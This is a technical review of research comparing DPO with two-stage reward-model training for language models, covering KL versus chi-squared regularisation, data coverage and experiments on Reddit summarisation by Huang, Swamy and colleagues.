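In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that poor coverage harms DPO and two-stage training for the same reason. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability, so it is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

In the gibberish example with $\beta = 1$, the reward model had to overrate C by an implausibly large amount before C dominated the output. But Huang and colleagues describe 0.05 as a standard value of $\beta$ for DPO. With that value, two-stage training would write C 90% of the time if the reward model scored it 0.77 above A. The limit on the KL divergence is then $40R'$, which may be too loose to exclude many bad policies.

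Huang and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the data can't reveal the mistake. Suppose the reference policy writes A half the time, B and C once in 2,000 each, and D the rest of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. A learner has 1,000 preference pairs and considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of B and C. About one time in seven, neither B nor C appears in any pair. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the results are:

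| | Share of A | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| After training with a KL penalty | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| After training with the penalty of Huang and colleagues | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

A KL penalty makes the policy far worse than it was before training, whichever method the developer uses. The probability of A, a good answer in the data, falls below its reference value. In the linear example, a drop in the probability of known answers was a sign of successful generalisation, but here it is a sign of failure.

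Their alternative adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself. In direct training, this means replacing DPO's implicit reward with

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

If an answer becomes 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, its implicit reward rises by $3\beta$ in DPO and by $22\beta$ in Huang and colleagues' new method, $\chi$PO. The same gap in reward therefore corresponds to a much smaller change in probability under $\chi$PO. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to 485 million under a KL penalty, but only by up to about 20 under the combined penalty.

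In the four-answer example, a developer using a KL penalty could also avoid most of the damage by raising $\beta$ to 0.15, which gives an average reward of 0.47. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no value of $\beta$ is adequate in general, because a small $\beta$ lets the policy exploit errors and a large one keeps it from learning enough.

The guarantee for $\chi$PO uses an average measure of coverage, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$. This coefficient is 2 for a policy that always writes A and 2,000 for one that always writes B. With a suitable $\beta$, $\chi$PO falls short of any policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With enough pairs, $\chi$PO can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies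 badly. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

The $\chi$PO guarantee contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward, so a range of 5 multiplies the bound by about 22,000. It also assumes that implicit rewards are bounded for every policy in the class and every answer. Without that assumption, $\chi$PO has the same weakness as DPO, because its loss also leaves out answers that never appear in a pair. As a practical substitute for the assumption, Huang and colleagues clip the implicit rewards in the loss, but clipping affects only answers in the data.

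Nonetheless, the result undermines the claim that direct training fails because it is offline. $\chi$PO uses the same fixed pairs as DPO and draws no samples during training. Huang and colleagues also prove strong guarantees for two-stage training with a chi-squared penalty, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether training is direct or two-stage. Several groups have proposed a simpler remedy, adding an imitation loss to DPO to keep the policy near the reference, but Huang and colleagues show that this also fails on the four-answer example.

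They tested $\chi$PO on the Reddit summarisation data with a model of 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

$\chi$PO is much more robust than DPO when training is long or the penalty is weak. With the standard setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, however, the difference is within the noise. A stronger penalty therefore did little for a well-tuned DPO run, the kind the puzzle concerns. The experiment didn't include an online method, so it doesn't show how much of the gap $\chi$PO could close.

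### Coverage that improves from round to round

Online training can also improve coverage by changing which answers it collects labels for. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses online DPO in rounds. With $n$ pairs from a fixed reference policy, the error shrinks only as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how badly the reference covers the best policy. An online learner can use a first batch of roughly $C$ pairs to find a somewhat better policy, then collect the next batch from that policy. The new pairs are more informative because they cover good answers better, and the process repeats. The paper argues that online DPO gets this benefit without deliberate exploration.

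The analysis assumes fresh feedback in every round, for instance from an AI judge, so each batch brings new information. A reward model fitted to the original pairs can't add new information. When the policy moves towards answers that those pairs covered poorly, the reward model may also label those answers poorly. The theorem therefore explains the value of collecting new labels better than it explains why training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning can beat fitting the language model directly to the preference data.

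### The case against coverage as the whole explanation

Gokul Swamy co-wrote both *The Importance of Online Data* and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. In the later paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, he and his colleagues accept that weak control over unseen answers contributes to the gap, but they give four reasons why it can't be the whole explanation.

HyPO gives DPO the kind of KL penalty that two-stage training has, but it still does not match full online methods. This is good evidence that the missing penalty does not explain all of DPO's disadvantage, although the PPO results come from a different paper. HyPO's improvement over DPO suggests that the penalty explains some of it.

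They also note that SimPO, a direct method with no explicit penalty for leaving a reference policy, has done well on several benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because a policy that starts from a good checkpoint and trains briefly may stay close to it without a penalty. SimPO's good results also don't show that it would gain nothing from better control.

They next argue that online methods still win on tasks where staying close to the reference model hardly matters. They cite a study by Choudhury and Sodhi that trains agents with feedback from an AI that has privileged information. That feedback could contain information missing from a fixed set of preference pairs, which would be a simpler explanation for the online advantage in that study.

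Finally, Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO even though both used the same loss and the same form of regularisation. They argue that a difference in regularisation therefore can't explain the gap.

This argument fails because the DPO loss controls only the answers it includes, and the two runs included different answers. The human pairs came from many different policies. The online pairs came from the run's starting policy, which was also its reference policy. The online run therefore covered the reference policy's answers better, so the coverage theory would predict an advantage for it.

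Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they also drew the offline pairs from the starting policy and had GPT-4o label them, a round of online DPO from the same starting policy did only about as well as offline DPO. A round that began from the offline DPO policy still did better, but it sampled from that policy instead of the starting one. If offline training had produced the gibberish policy, 25 samples from it would almost certainly include C, and the DPO loss would then act on C for the first time.

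Swamy and colleagues also compared the policies without a judge. For each policy, they added its loss on the preference data to its KL divergence from the reference, estimating the divergence from the policy's own samples. Online DPO still did better. Because the total includes the KL divergence, better control of unseen answers could explain some of the improvement.

But sampling C is useful only if the reward model ranks it below A. No labeller compared C with anything, so the reward model has to generalise correctly from A and B.

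## Controlled experiments on one fixed set of preferences

Swamy and colleagues trained models by both routes on one set of human preferences and measured the difference, because no proof settles how well a particular reward model generalises. This is the most direct test of the puzzle, since both routes used the same labels, prompts and starting checkpoint.

### The matched runs

Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation data and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries, then started every later run at that size from the fine-tuned model. Their preference data had 92,900 training pairs, more than the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues reported.

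The direct route was one pass of DPO over these pairs. The two-stage route trained a reward model of the same size on the same pairs, then ran one pass of online DPO on the best and worst of 25 summaries per prompt. The starting policy generated these summaries, about 2.3 million in total. At 128 pairs per update, one pass is about 726 updates on either route, but the two-stage route uses far more compute because it also has to train the reward model and generate the summaries.

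This training is online only in a weak sense, because the policy generated all its summaries before the pass began. By the end of the pass, it was learning from text that an earlier version of itself had produced. Swamy and colleagues generated the summaries in advance to save compute and to keep the two methods similar.

Poor tuning of the DPO baseline is unlikely to explain the results. In the 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues say that they spent a lot of time tuning DPO and that its scores were well above those in earlier work. They then used the settings they had chosen for DPO in the online runs.

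Each policy summarised 600 posts that it had not seen in training. GPT-4o compared each summary with a human-written one and chose the better one based on accuracy, coverage and coherence. GPT-4o was not used in training in the main experiment, so the online runs could not learn its particular preferences. The win rates are not adjusted for length, but a 53-token cap limited how much a policy could gain by writing longer summaries.

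### Win rates and their margin of error

These are the averages over three training seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after one pass of DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fairest comparison is between one pass of DPO and online DPO from the starting model, because both runs make the same number of updates and use the same reference policy. Online DPO leads by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. DPO alone achieves about four-fifths of online DPO's improvement over the starting model, so the gap to explain is fairly modest.

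With only 600 posts, chance matters. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{600}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

Averaging three seeds reduces this to 1.2 points if their results are independent, and by less if all three were tested on the same posts. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of 1.7 to 2.9 points. It could be smaller if both methods summarised the same posts, because a post that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. The main gap is therefore two to four standard errors at each size. It is also nearly the same at both sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of two or three points, such as the gain from a second pass of DPO, could easily be noise.

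Swamy and colleagues also stress the last row of the table, where a round of online DPO raised the smaller model's DPO policy from 49.7% to 59.3% without new human labels. They conclude that more can be extracted from a reward model than from a policy trained on the same pairs. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached only 52.2%, so extra updates alone don't explain the improvement.

However, the second pass of DPO is not an exact control. It still penalised distance from the starting model, while the online round penalised distance from the DPO policy. Changing the reference in this way can have the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a better control would also use the DPO policy as the reference for the second pass. The extra freedom to move away from the starting model isn't always useful, since the larger model did no better when the online round began from the DPO policy than from the starting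 model.

### What else changes with the training pairs

Swamy and colleagues emphasise that offline and online DPO differ only in their training data. But the online pairs differ from the human pairs in several ways, any of which could contribute to the gap.

A reward model's labels are more consistent than human labels. Suppose labellers choose the better of two summaries 73% of the time. Out of 100 similar pairs, 73 move the policy in the right direction and 27 move it back, for a net effect of 46. A reward model that has learned to prefer one kind of summary labels all 100 the same way. The same number of updates then moves the policy about twice as far, although in the wrong direction if the reward model is mistaken. A developer could get this advantage without fresh samples by having the reward model relabel the original pairs.

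The summaries in each online pair also differ more in score. If the scores of the 25 summaries follow a bell curve, the best and worst are on average 3.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two summaries picked at random. The best summary always wins, although under the Bradley-Terry model with a standard deviation of 0.5 in reward, the worst should win about 12% of the time. Leaving out those wins has much the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.

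Giving DPO a smaller $\beta$ too would probably not help it catch up by much, since its win rate collapsed when Huang and colleagues made $\beta$ ten times smaller. If online training can safely optimise harder, that may be because it receives feedback on what the policy writes.

The low sampling temperature focuses this feedback on the summary the policy is most likely to write. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Swamy and colleagues sampled at 0.1, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the tenth power. If the policy would normally choose one token 60% of the time and another 40%, it now chooses the first 98% of the time. The 25 summaries are therefore mostly small variations on the most likely one. The evaluation used a temperature of 0.01, so it tested almost exactly that summary. Online pairs show how to improve it, while many of the human pairs compare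 summaries the policy would rarely write.

The loss may also differ slightly between the online and offline runs. Swamy and colleagues multiplied the network's raw token scores by 10 in the online runs to match the sampling temperature, and they mention this step only for those runs. If they left it out of offline DPO, the same change in the network would move the implicit reward about ten times as far online as offline. Relative to the raw scores, that is like training online with a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 0.05. It isn't obvious which route this would favour.

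### Whether online training is easier to optimise

One rival explanation is that offline training is harder to optimise. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* argues that offline methods have to escape additional local minima, which are network settings that no small change can improve, even though better settings exist elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues reply that this argument came from comparing DPO with PPO. In their own experiment, both routes minimise the same loss over the same number of examples, so they see no reason why one should be easier.

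This reply is incomplete because the difficulty of minimising the same formula also depends on the data. Logistic regression takes longer to learn a pattern from noisy labels than from clean ones, and the online labels are cleaner in the sense that one reward model assigned them all.

Swamy and colleagues also tested their Sudoku idea, that redundant samples might reduce the computation needed. If so, adding more redundant samples should help. They therefore had the policy summarize the posts from the fine-tuning data as well, and labelled these summaries with the same reward model.

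| Online DPO from the starting model | Original prompts | With extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 56.1% | 56.6% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 60.8% | 61.2% |

They describe this as nearly tripling the training set, although adding 117,000 posts to 92,900 pairs would make it about 2.3 times as large. Either way, the gains of 0.5 and 0.4 points are far smaller than the margin of error.

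The result is good evidence that a shortage of scored samples wasn't limiting online DPO. If each run again made one pass through its data, it also shows that more than doubling the number of updates had little effect. But the hypothesis was meant to explain why online DPO beats offline DPO, which it already does with the original prompts. Redundant samples from those prompts could have made the problem much easier, even if adding more gave little further benefit.

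A more informative experiment would keep the reward model fixed and reduce the number of online pairs. If online DPO trained on 5,000 pairs of its own summaries still beat offline DPO, the number of redundant examples could hardly explain the advantage.

### Whether reward models make better use of varied data

Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies do from varied data. The Reddit pairs contain summaries from many policies. A reward model might learn from all of them, while a policy learns little from comparing summaries unlike its own.

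This is certainly true for some tasks. In the 2025 version, Swamy and colleagues give the example of learning to solve a maze. Training a reward model requires only some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each paired with a worse route, which can be almost any other. Learning the best policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn at every point in the maze.

Swamy and colleagues used summaries to test whether reward models owe their advantage to varied data. They built a narrower dataset in which the starting 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote two summaries for each prompt and GPT-4o chose the better one. They then repeated the whole comparison with these pairs in place of the human ones. If varied data explains the advantage, the advantage should shrink on this dataset.

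| Training | Human labels, summaries from many sources | GPT-4o labels, summaries from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Online DPO after one pass of DPO | 59.3% | 65.2% |

Swamy and colleagues rely on the last row, where online DPO still improved the DPO policy by 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 in the main experiment. Narrow data had therefore not removed the advantage. They find the middle row unsurprising because that run roughly amounts to relabelling the starting model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o.

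But the like-for-like comparison is in the middle row, where the gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Both the varied-data hypothesis and the coverage theory predict this drop. A third explanation is that GPT-4o labels more consistently than a crowd of people, which would leave less noise for the reward model to remove. The experiment changed both the summaries and the labeller, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

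It is also possible that the gap did not really change. It fell by 4.4 points, from 6.4 to 2.0, but the standard error of that drop is between 2.4 and 4.1 points. Swamy and colleagues had 6,550 test posts available. Using ten times as many as they did would have cut the error from the choice of posts by about two-thirds, which might have been enough to show whether the gap really shrinks.

The remaining 2.0 points may not come from the reward model's judgement either, because DPO trained on two random samples per prompt, while online DPO trained on the best and worst of 25. A fair comparison would have GPT-4o pick the best and worst of the same 25 summaries and then train DPO on its choices.

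The 8.4-point gain after DPO is harder to dismiss, but it lacks a control because Swamy and colleagues report no second pass of DPO in this experiment. If a second pass added 2.5 points, as in the main experiment, 5.9 points of the gain would remain, and some of that could come from moving the reference policy. Still, a reward model trained only on the starting model's summaries evidently ranked the DPO policy's summaries usefully.

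GPT-4o was also both labeller and judge here, with the same instructions in each role. All three trained policies could therefore learn its preferences, which may partly explain why every score in the right-hand column is higher. DPO on the starting model's own summaries scored 56.8%, almost the same as the 56.1% that online DPO achieved with a reward model fitted to human labels. But DPO had the advantage of labels from the judge itself, so the similar scores don't show that the source of the summaries matters and the reward model doesn't.

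### The gap with fewer human labels

Swamy and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that two-stage training requires less data than direct training. The most relevant experiment is in the 2025 version, where they trained models with both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference pairs. Online DPO from the starting model stayed ahead of offline DPO by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points.

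This figure is hard to reconcile with the main results. In the later version of the paper, the same two methods are only 6.4 and 5.9 points apart on the full dataset. Chance could explain a discrepancy of about 5 points at one dataset size, but is a less convincing explanation for a gap that stayed above 10 points at every size. The runs or their evaluation may have changed between versions. The later figures are the safer estimate of the gap's size because the win rates behind them are available for two models. The older experiment is more useful as evidence about the trend.

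The constant gap is somewhat surprising, because a reward model fitted to a small fraction of the pairs should make more mistakes, and a policy trained on its scores should be worse as a result. But DPO's performance drops just as much when pairs are scarce. In the GPT-2 experiments by Shi and colleagues, the reward model's lead grew as the number of pairs fell, although they measured how well each model had learned the preferences, not how good the resulting policy was.

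Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. They think the gap stays constant here because even the full dataset is far too small for that. The result is compatible with this explanation but doesn't favour it over the others. Online pairs have consistent labels, large contrasts and summaries from the policy itself whether the reward model learned from 10,000 human labels or 90,000, so these properties could also produce a constant gap.

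A constant gap in win rates also doesn't show how many labels a developer would save, because that depends on how much DPO improves with more data. If doubling the dataset raised DPO's win rate by 6 points, DPO would need twice as many labels to close a 6-point gap. If each doubling raised it by only 1 point, DPO would need 64 times as many.

### Separating the reward model from the fresh samples

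The main experiment replaces human labels with the reward model's and, at the same time, replaces summaries from many sources with the policy's own. An intermediate run would keep the original summaries and relabel them with the reward model. If DPO on the relabelled pairs reached 56%, consistent labels alone would explain the gap for the smaller model. If it stayed at 50%, the policy's own samples would matter, either because they match what the policy writes or because best-of-25 selection gives clearer contrasts. To separate those two explanations, a developer could train on random pairs of the policy's summaries instead of the best and worst.

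Changes to the loss might also close the gap without new samples. *Humanline* (Liu, 2026) modified DPO and two other training objectives to reflect how people misperceive probabilities. The modified versions could match online training even when they learned from old data that the policy hadn't written, on tasks with and without checkable answers. If that also held for the Reddit summaries, DPO's 6-point deficit would be a weakness of its loss, and a developer could remove the deficit while still fitting the policy directly to the human pairs.

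## The explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues conclude that two-stage training does better because judging answers is easier to learn than writing them. They call this difference a generation-verification gap, where the policy is the generator and the reward model is the verifier. They examined six hypotheses and found the least evidence against this one, which does not show that it is true.

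The argument has four steps:

1. For many tasks, the reward is a simpler function than the policy that maximises it.
2. Neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the same network could represent both. A reward model fitted to a limited number of preference pairs therefore tends to be fairly simple.
3. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for this simple reward.
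4. Two-stage training therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches every policy the network can represent. The smaller search needs fewer labelled pairs.

None of these steps requires new information about human preferences. The explanation relies on a built-in assumption that those preferences are fairly simple to judge. This assumption helps only if it is true, much as the rule that set small averages to zero relied on most of the means being zero.

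### A maze with an unknown exit

In the maze example, a reward model only has to recognise routes that reach the goal, while a policy has to choose the correct turn at every junction.

Suppose the maze has 100 cells, and the learner has a map of the walls but doesn't know which cell is the exit. There are then 100 possible rewards, one for each exit. A policy chooses one of four directions in each cell, so there are $4^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{60}$. If each label provides at most one bit, a learner needs at least 7 labels to tell 100 exits apart, and at least 200 to tell all the policies apart.

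Once the learner has identified the exit, it can use the map to work out the best direction in every cell without more labels. Reinforcement learning similarly uses the reward model to work out which token a language model should add next. The language model's equivalent of the map doesn't have to be learned, because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result.

A direct learner could save as many labels by considering only the 100 policies that each head for a single exit. The DPO loss doesn't impose this restriction, because it doesn't distinguish these policies from others that also fit the labels but wander in cells the labels don't cover. The saving therefore comes from restricting the search, and a reward model is a convenient way to restrict it. Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how else a developer could do so.

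### Problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find

Anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication. Someone given only 8,633 may have to try dividing it by 24 primes to find its factors. As numbers get longer, multiplication stays fast, but every known method of factoring on an ordinary computer becomes impractically slow.

Computer scientists study such differences through the classes P and NP. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most believe that some problems in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it. Swamy and colleagues trace the idea to a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956.

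Factoring is easy to turn into a preference task. The prompt is a number, the answer is a pair of factors, and labellers prefer correct answers. A reward model for this task has to learn only multiplication, not the factoring that a good policy must learn.

For summaries, this is only an analogy. P and NP concern computing time, whereas the hypothesis concerns how many labelled examples a learner needs. A function can be quick to compute and still be practically impossible to learn from examples, as good encryption requires. There is also no proof that writing a good summary is harder than recognising one, in either sense. (Swamy and colleagues measure difficulty by the depth of a circuit, but a circuit of depth about $n$ can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits if it is wide enough. The total size of the circuit would be a better measure.)

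The third step can also fail in extreme cases. If no practical network can factor long numbers, reinforcement learning can't produce a policy that does, however accurate the reward model is. The hypothesis therefore applies best to tasks where a good policy is hard to learn from labels but still within the network's abilities.

### Why networks of the same size might not tie

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a classical version of this argument in 2000, for learning from demonstrations. Under standard statistical theory, learning the reward takes fewer examples than learning the policy if the reward comes from a much smaller family.

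Swamy and colleagues can't use this argument directly, because they built their reward models and policies from the same network. If the two can express the same functions, there are as many candidate reward models as candidate policies, and the theory predicts that the two methods will perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues also note that this kind of theory often predicts the behaviour of deep networks poorly.

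Their solution is to look at which functions training tends to find. A large network can represent very complicated functions, but in practice training often finds a simple one that fits the data. Researchers have proposed several reasons, including that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights and that networks learn smooth patterns before finely detailed ones. Swamy and colleagues don't commit to any of these, since their hypothesis requires only that simple functions need fewer examples to learn.

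The same tendency affects direct training, but it may favour the wrong policies, because a policy that is optimal for a simple reward need not be simple itself. In the maze, "always go right" is a very simple policy, and it might fit a handful of labels. The policy that heads for a particular exit may turn dozens of times, even though its reward is just the exit's location.

This step is plausible, but Swamy and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of the rewards or policies that their networks learned. They suggest measuring it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network.

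### Proper and improper learning

Swamy and colleagues also state the hypothesis in terms from statistical learning theory. A proper learner must choose its answer from the class of functions assumed to contain the true function, while an improper learner may choose from a larger class.

Suppose the truth is a straight line, and a statistician has 100 observations with noise of variance 1. A proper learner fits a straight line, which has two coefficients, and its expected squared error averages 0.02 at the observed points. An improper learner might fit a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten coefficients. The polynomial can also represent a straight line, but its expected error is 0.10 because the statistician must use the same data to rule out many curves.

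Improper learning can still be worthwhile because a larger class is sometimes easier to search. Swamy and colleagues point out that it reduces computation in some theoretical problems but may require many more examples. In their view, DPO makes the same tradeoff. It avoids the computation needed to generate and score answers, but it has to search all policies instead of only those that are optimal for simple rewards.

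The terms fit preference training only loosely. In the textbook definition, someone specifies the class in advance. Here the reward model may be any function the network can represent, and "simple" describes whatever training tends to find. Without an independent definition of simplicity, nobody can check whether a particular policy belongs to the restricted set, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

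### The theorem about the restricted search

Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training with a restricted set of rewards is equivalent to maximum likelihood over a restricted set of policies. Let $R_{\text{sim}}$ be the set of simple rewards. The corresponding set of policies is

$$\Pi(R_{\text{sim}}) = \Big\{\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) \;:\; r\in R_{\text{sim}}\Big\}$$

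The set $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$ contains, for each simple reward, the policy in $\Pi$ closest to the soft-optimal one. By the theorem, if $\Pi$ contains the soft-optimal policy for every reward in $R_{\text{sim}}$, then fitting a reward from $R_{\text{sim}}$ and optimising it exactly gives the same policies as choosing the members of $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$ that make the labels most likely.

The proof is similar to that of the equivalence theorem, and again uses $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus instead of the reference policy. The soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$ gives every label the same probability as the reward $r$ does, so the best-fitting reward corresponds to the best-fitting policy. The argument also works with a reference policy if direct training uses the DPO loss and $\Pi$ contains the corresponding soft-optimal policies.

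The condition is weaker than the one in the equivalence theorem, because the network has to represent the best policies only for simple rewards. The 2025 version also required the implicit reward of the best restricted policy to belong to $R_{\text{sim}}$. The later version rightly drops this, since that implicit reward differs from a member of $R_{\text{sim}}$ only by a constant for each prompt.

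However, the theorem holds for any set of rewards, simple or not. Suppose a developer allows only rewards that depend on an answer's length. Two-stage training then returns the policy that best fits the labels among those that are optimal for such rewards, and this policy could be terrible. The theorem describes the effect of restricting the rewards, but it doesn't show that the restriction improves the policy. That depends on whether human preferences are simple and whether reward models find simple rewards, neither of which the theorem establishes.

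### How a one-to-one mapping can join a simple object to a complex one

The equivalence results seem to conflict with the idea that rewards are simpler than policies. If rewards and soft-optimal policies correspond one to one, apart from shifts in the reward that don't change the policy, the two may seem equally hard to learn.

Swamy and colleagues answer that a mapping can be one-to-one and still be much harder to compute in one direction than in the other. Each pair of primes has exactly one product, and that product determines the pair, but multiplying two primes is far easier than factoring the result.

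The mapping between rewards and policies has a similar asymmetry. Computing an answer's reward from a policy only requires adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which takes one pass through the network. Computing a policy from a reward requires working out how promising each possible next token is, which depends on all the ways the answer could continue. A reward therefore can't be much harder to compute than its soft-optimal policy, but the policy can be far harder to compute than the reward.

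Unlike a separate reward model, a DPO policy has to learn the value of what may follow each token, so calling it "secretly a reward model" obscures this difference. Swamy and colleagues conclude that DPO still faces the difficulty of learning to write, even though its loss looks like a reward model's. Razin and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a policy's implicit reward can rank answers correctly before the policy can write good ones.

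### Reward models of different sizes

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues trained reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used them to choose the best of up to 25 summaries. The summaries came from policies with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. GPT-4o then judged the chosen summaries.

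With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, much smaller reward models did nearly as well as one of the same size. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models gave no discernible improvement. A larger policy, however, produced better summaries.

This shows that a developer can save computing by using a small reward model for this task. It is weaker evidence that judging is simpler than writing to learn from preference labels. All the reward models used the same labels, so a shortage of labels or noise in them could have limited all three equally. The low sampling temperature also made the 25 candidates similar, so choosing among them with a better reward model could have improved the results only a little.

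The comparison between policies is also limited because the policies had received no preference training. It shows that larger models write better summaries after imitation, but not how many preference labels a model needs to learn to write well. A more informative experiment would take reward models and directly trained policies of several sizes and measure how much each improves with more labels. It could also include much smaller reward models, to find the size at which their judgments start to get worse.

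Shi and colleagues interpret the same results slightly differently, as evidence that a policy has to be larger than a reward model to avoid misspecification. On this reading, a small policy does badly because it can't represent the best behaviour. Swamy and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, assumes that the policy class contains the best policies for simple rewards.

The judge's size matters more in some other tasks. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained language models to judge the answers of a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Training improved the accuracy of a judge with 32 billion parameters by 10%, but it hardly improved a judge the same size as the policy. Reinforcement learning with this smaller judge didn't improve the policy.

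This result is consistent with the generation-verification hypothesis if judging these answers is about as hard as producing them. A judge of the policy's size would then have no advantage. But the result shows that the findings about summaries may not carry over to other tasks. The larger judge's success doesn't solve the puzzle, because a larger checkpoint can contain knowledge the policy lacks.

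### Two-word summaries

Swamy and colleagues also looked for tasks where their hypothesis predicts that two-stage training has no advantage. One way to close the gap in difficulty between judging and writing is to make the answers very short. If an answer is a single token, the policy doesn't have to plan ahead, and its best probabilities follow directly from the rewards.

The researchers asked for two-word summaries and cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the pairs of summaries, wrote the comparison summaries for the test and judged the results. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the pairs, then ran a round of online DPO starting from that policy.

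In their other test, they used a more complicated reward. The next table shows the results of both tests, and its first row repeats the corresponding results for ordinary summaries. All of the policies have 1.4 billion parameters.

| Task and measure | Starting model | DPO, one pass | Online DPO after DPO | DPO, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 26.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 52.2% |
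| Two-word summaries, win rate | 6.3% | 21.9% | 23.2% | not reported |
| Overlap with a hidden summary, ROUGE-L | not reported | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The online round raised the win rate by only 1.3 points for two-word summaries, compared with 9.6 for ordinary ones. The difference in win rates, 22% versus 50%, affects how much a point changes the odds of winning, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because the odds were multiplied by only 1.08 for two-word summaries and by 1.47 for ordinary ones.

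Swamy and colleagues used 6,000 posts for this test, ten times as many as in the main experiment. This makes the standard error of the difference about 0.4 to 0.8 points, small enough to detect a gain like the one for ordinary summaries. The policies also had plenty of room to improve, since one as good as GPT-4o would have won half the comparisons.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the coverage theory also predicts a smaller advantage for online training when answers are shorter. Shortening the answers affects coverage as well as the difficulty of planning, because there are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones, so the preference pairs can cover them better.

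Short answers also give online DPO less to learn from. Suppose that, at the low sampling temperature, each token differs from the most likely choice 1% of the time. All 25 samples of a four-token summary would be identical 37% of the time, while 25 samples of a fifty-token summary would almost never be. If the best and worst samples are identical, training on them with the DPO loss doesn't change the policy.

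The reward model may also have been poor at judging the policy's summaries, because it was trained only on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both summaries. Swamy and colleagues don't report its accuracy on this task. They also don't report results for online DPO from the starting model, which would have been the closest match to one pass of ordinary DPO.

### Word overlap with a hidden summary

In the other test, Swamy and colleagues made judging harder instead of making writing easier. They rewarded summaries by ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "my boss refuses to pay overtime" and the model writes "boss will not pay my overtime", the longest shared sequence is "boss, pay, overtime", which is three of the six words in each, so the score is 0.5.

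The reward model's input included the post and the generated summary, but not the reference summary. Swamy and colleagues argue that a perfect judge would need a table containing the reference summary for every post. Anyone with that table could also write a perfect summary by copying from it, so judging would be no simpler than writing.

The starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores formed a preference pair. After DPO on these pairs, the policy scored 0.354 on new posts. An online round with a learned reward model left the score almost unchanged at 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly to 0.358.

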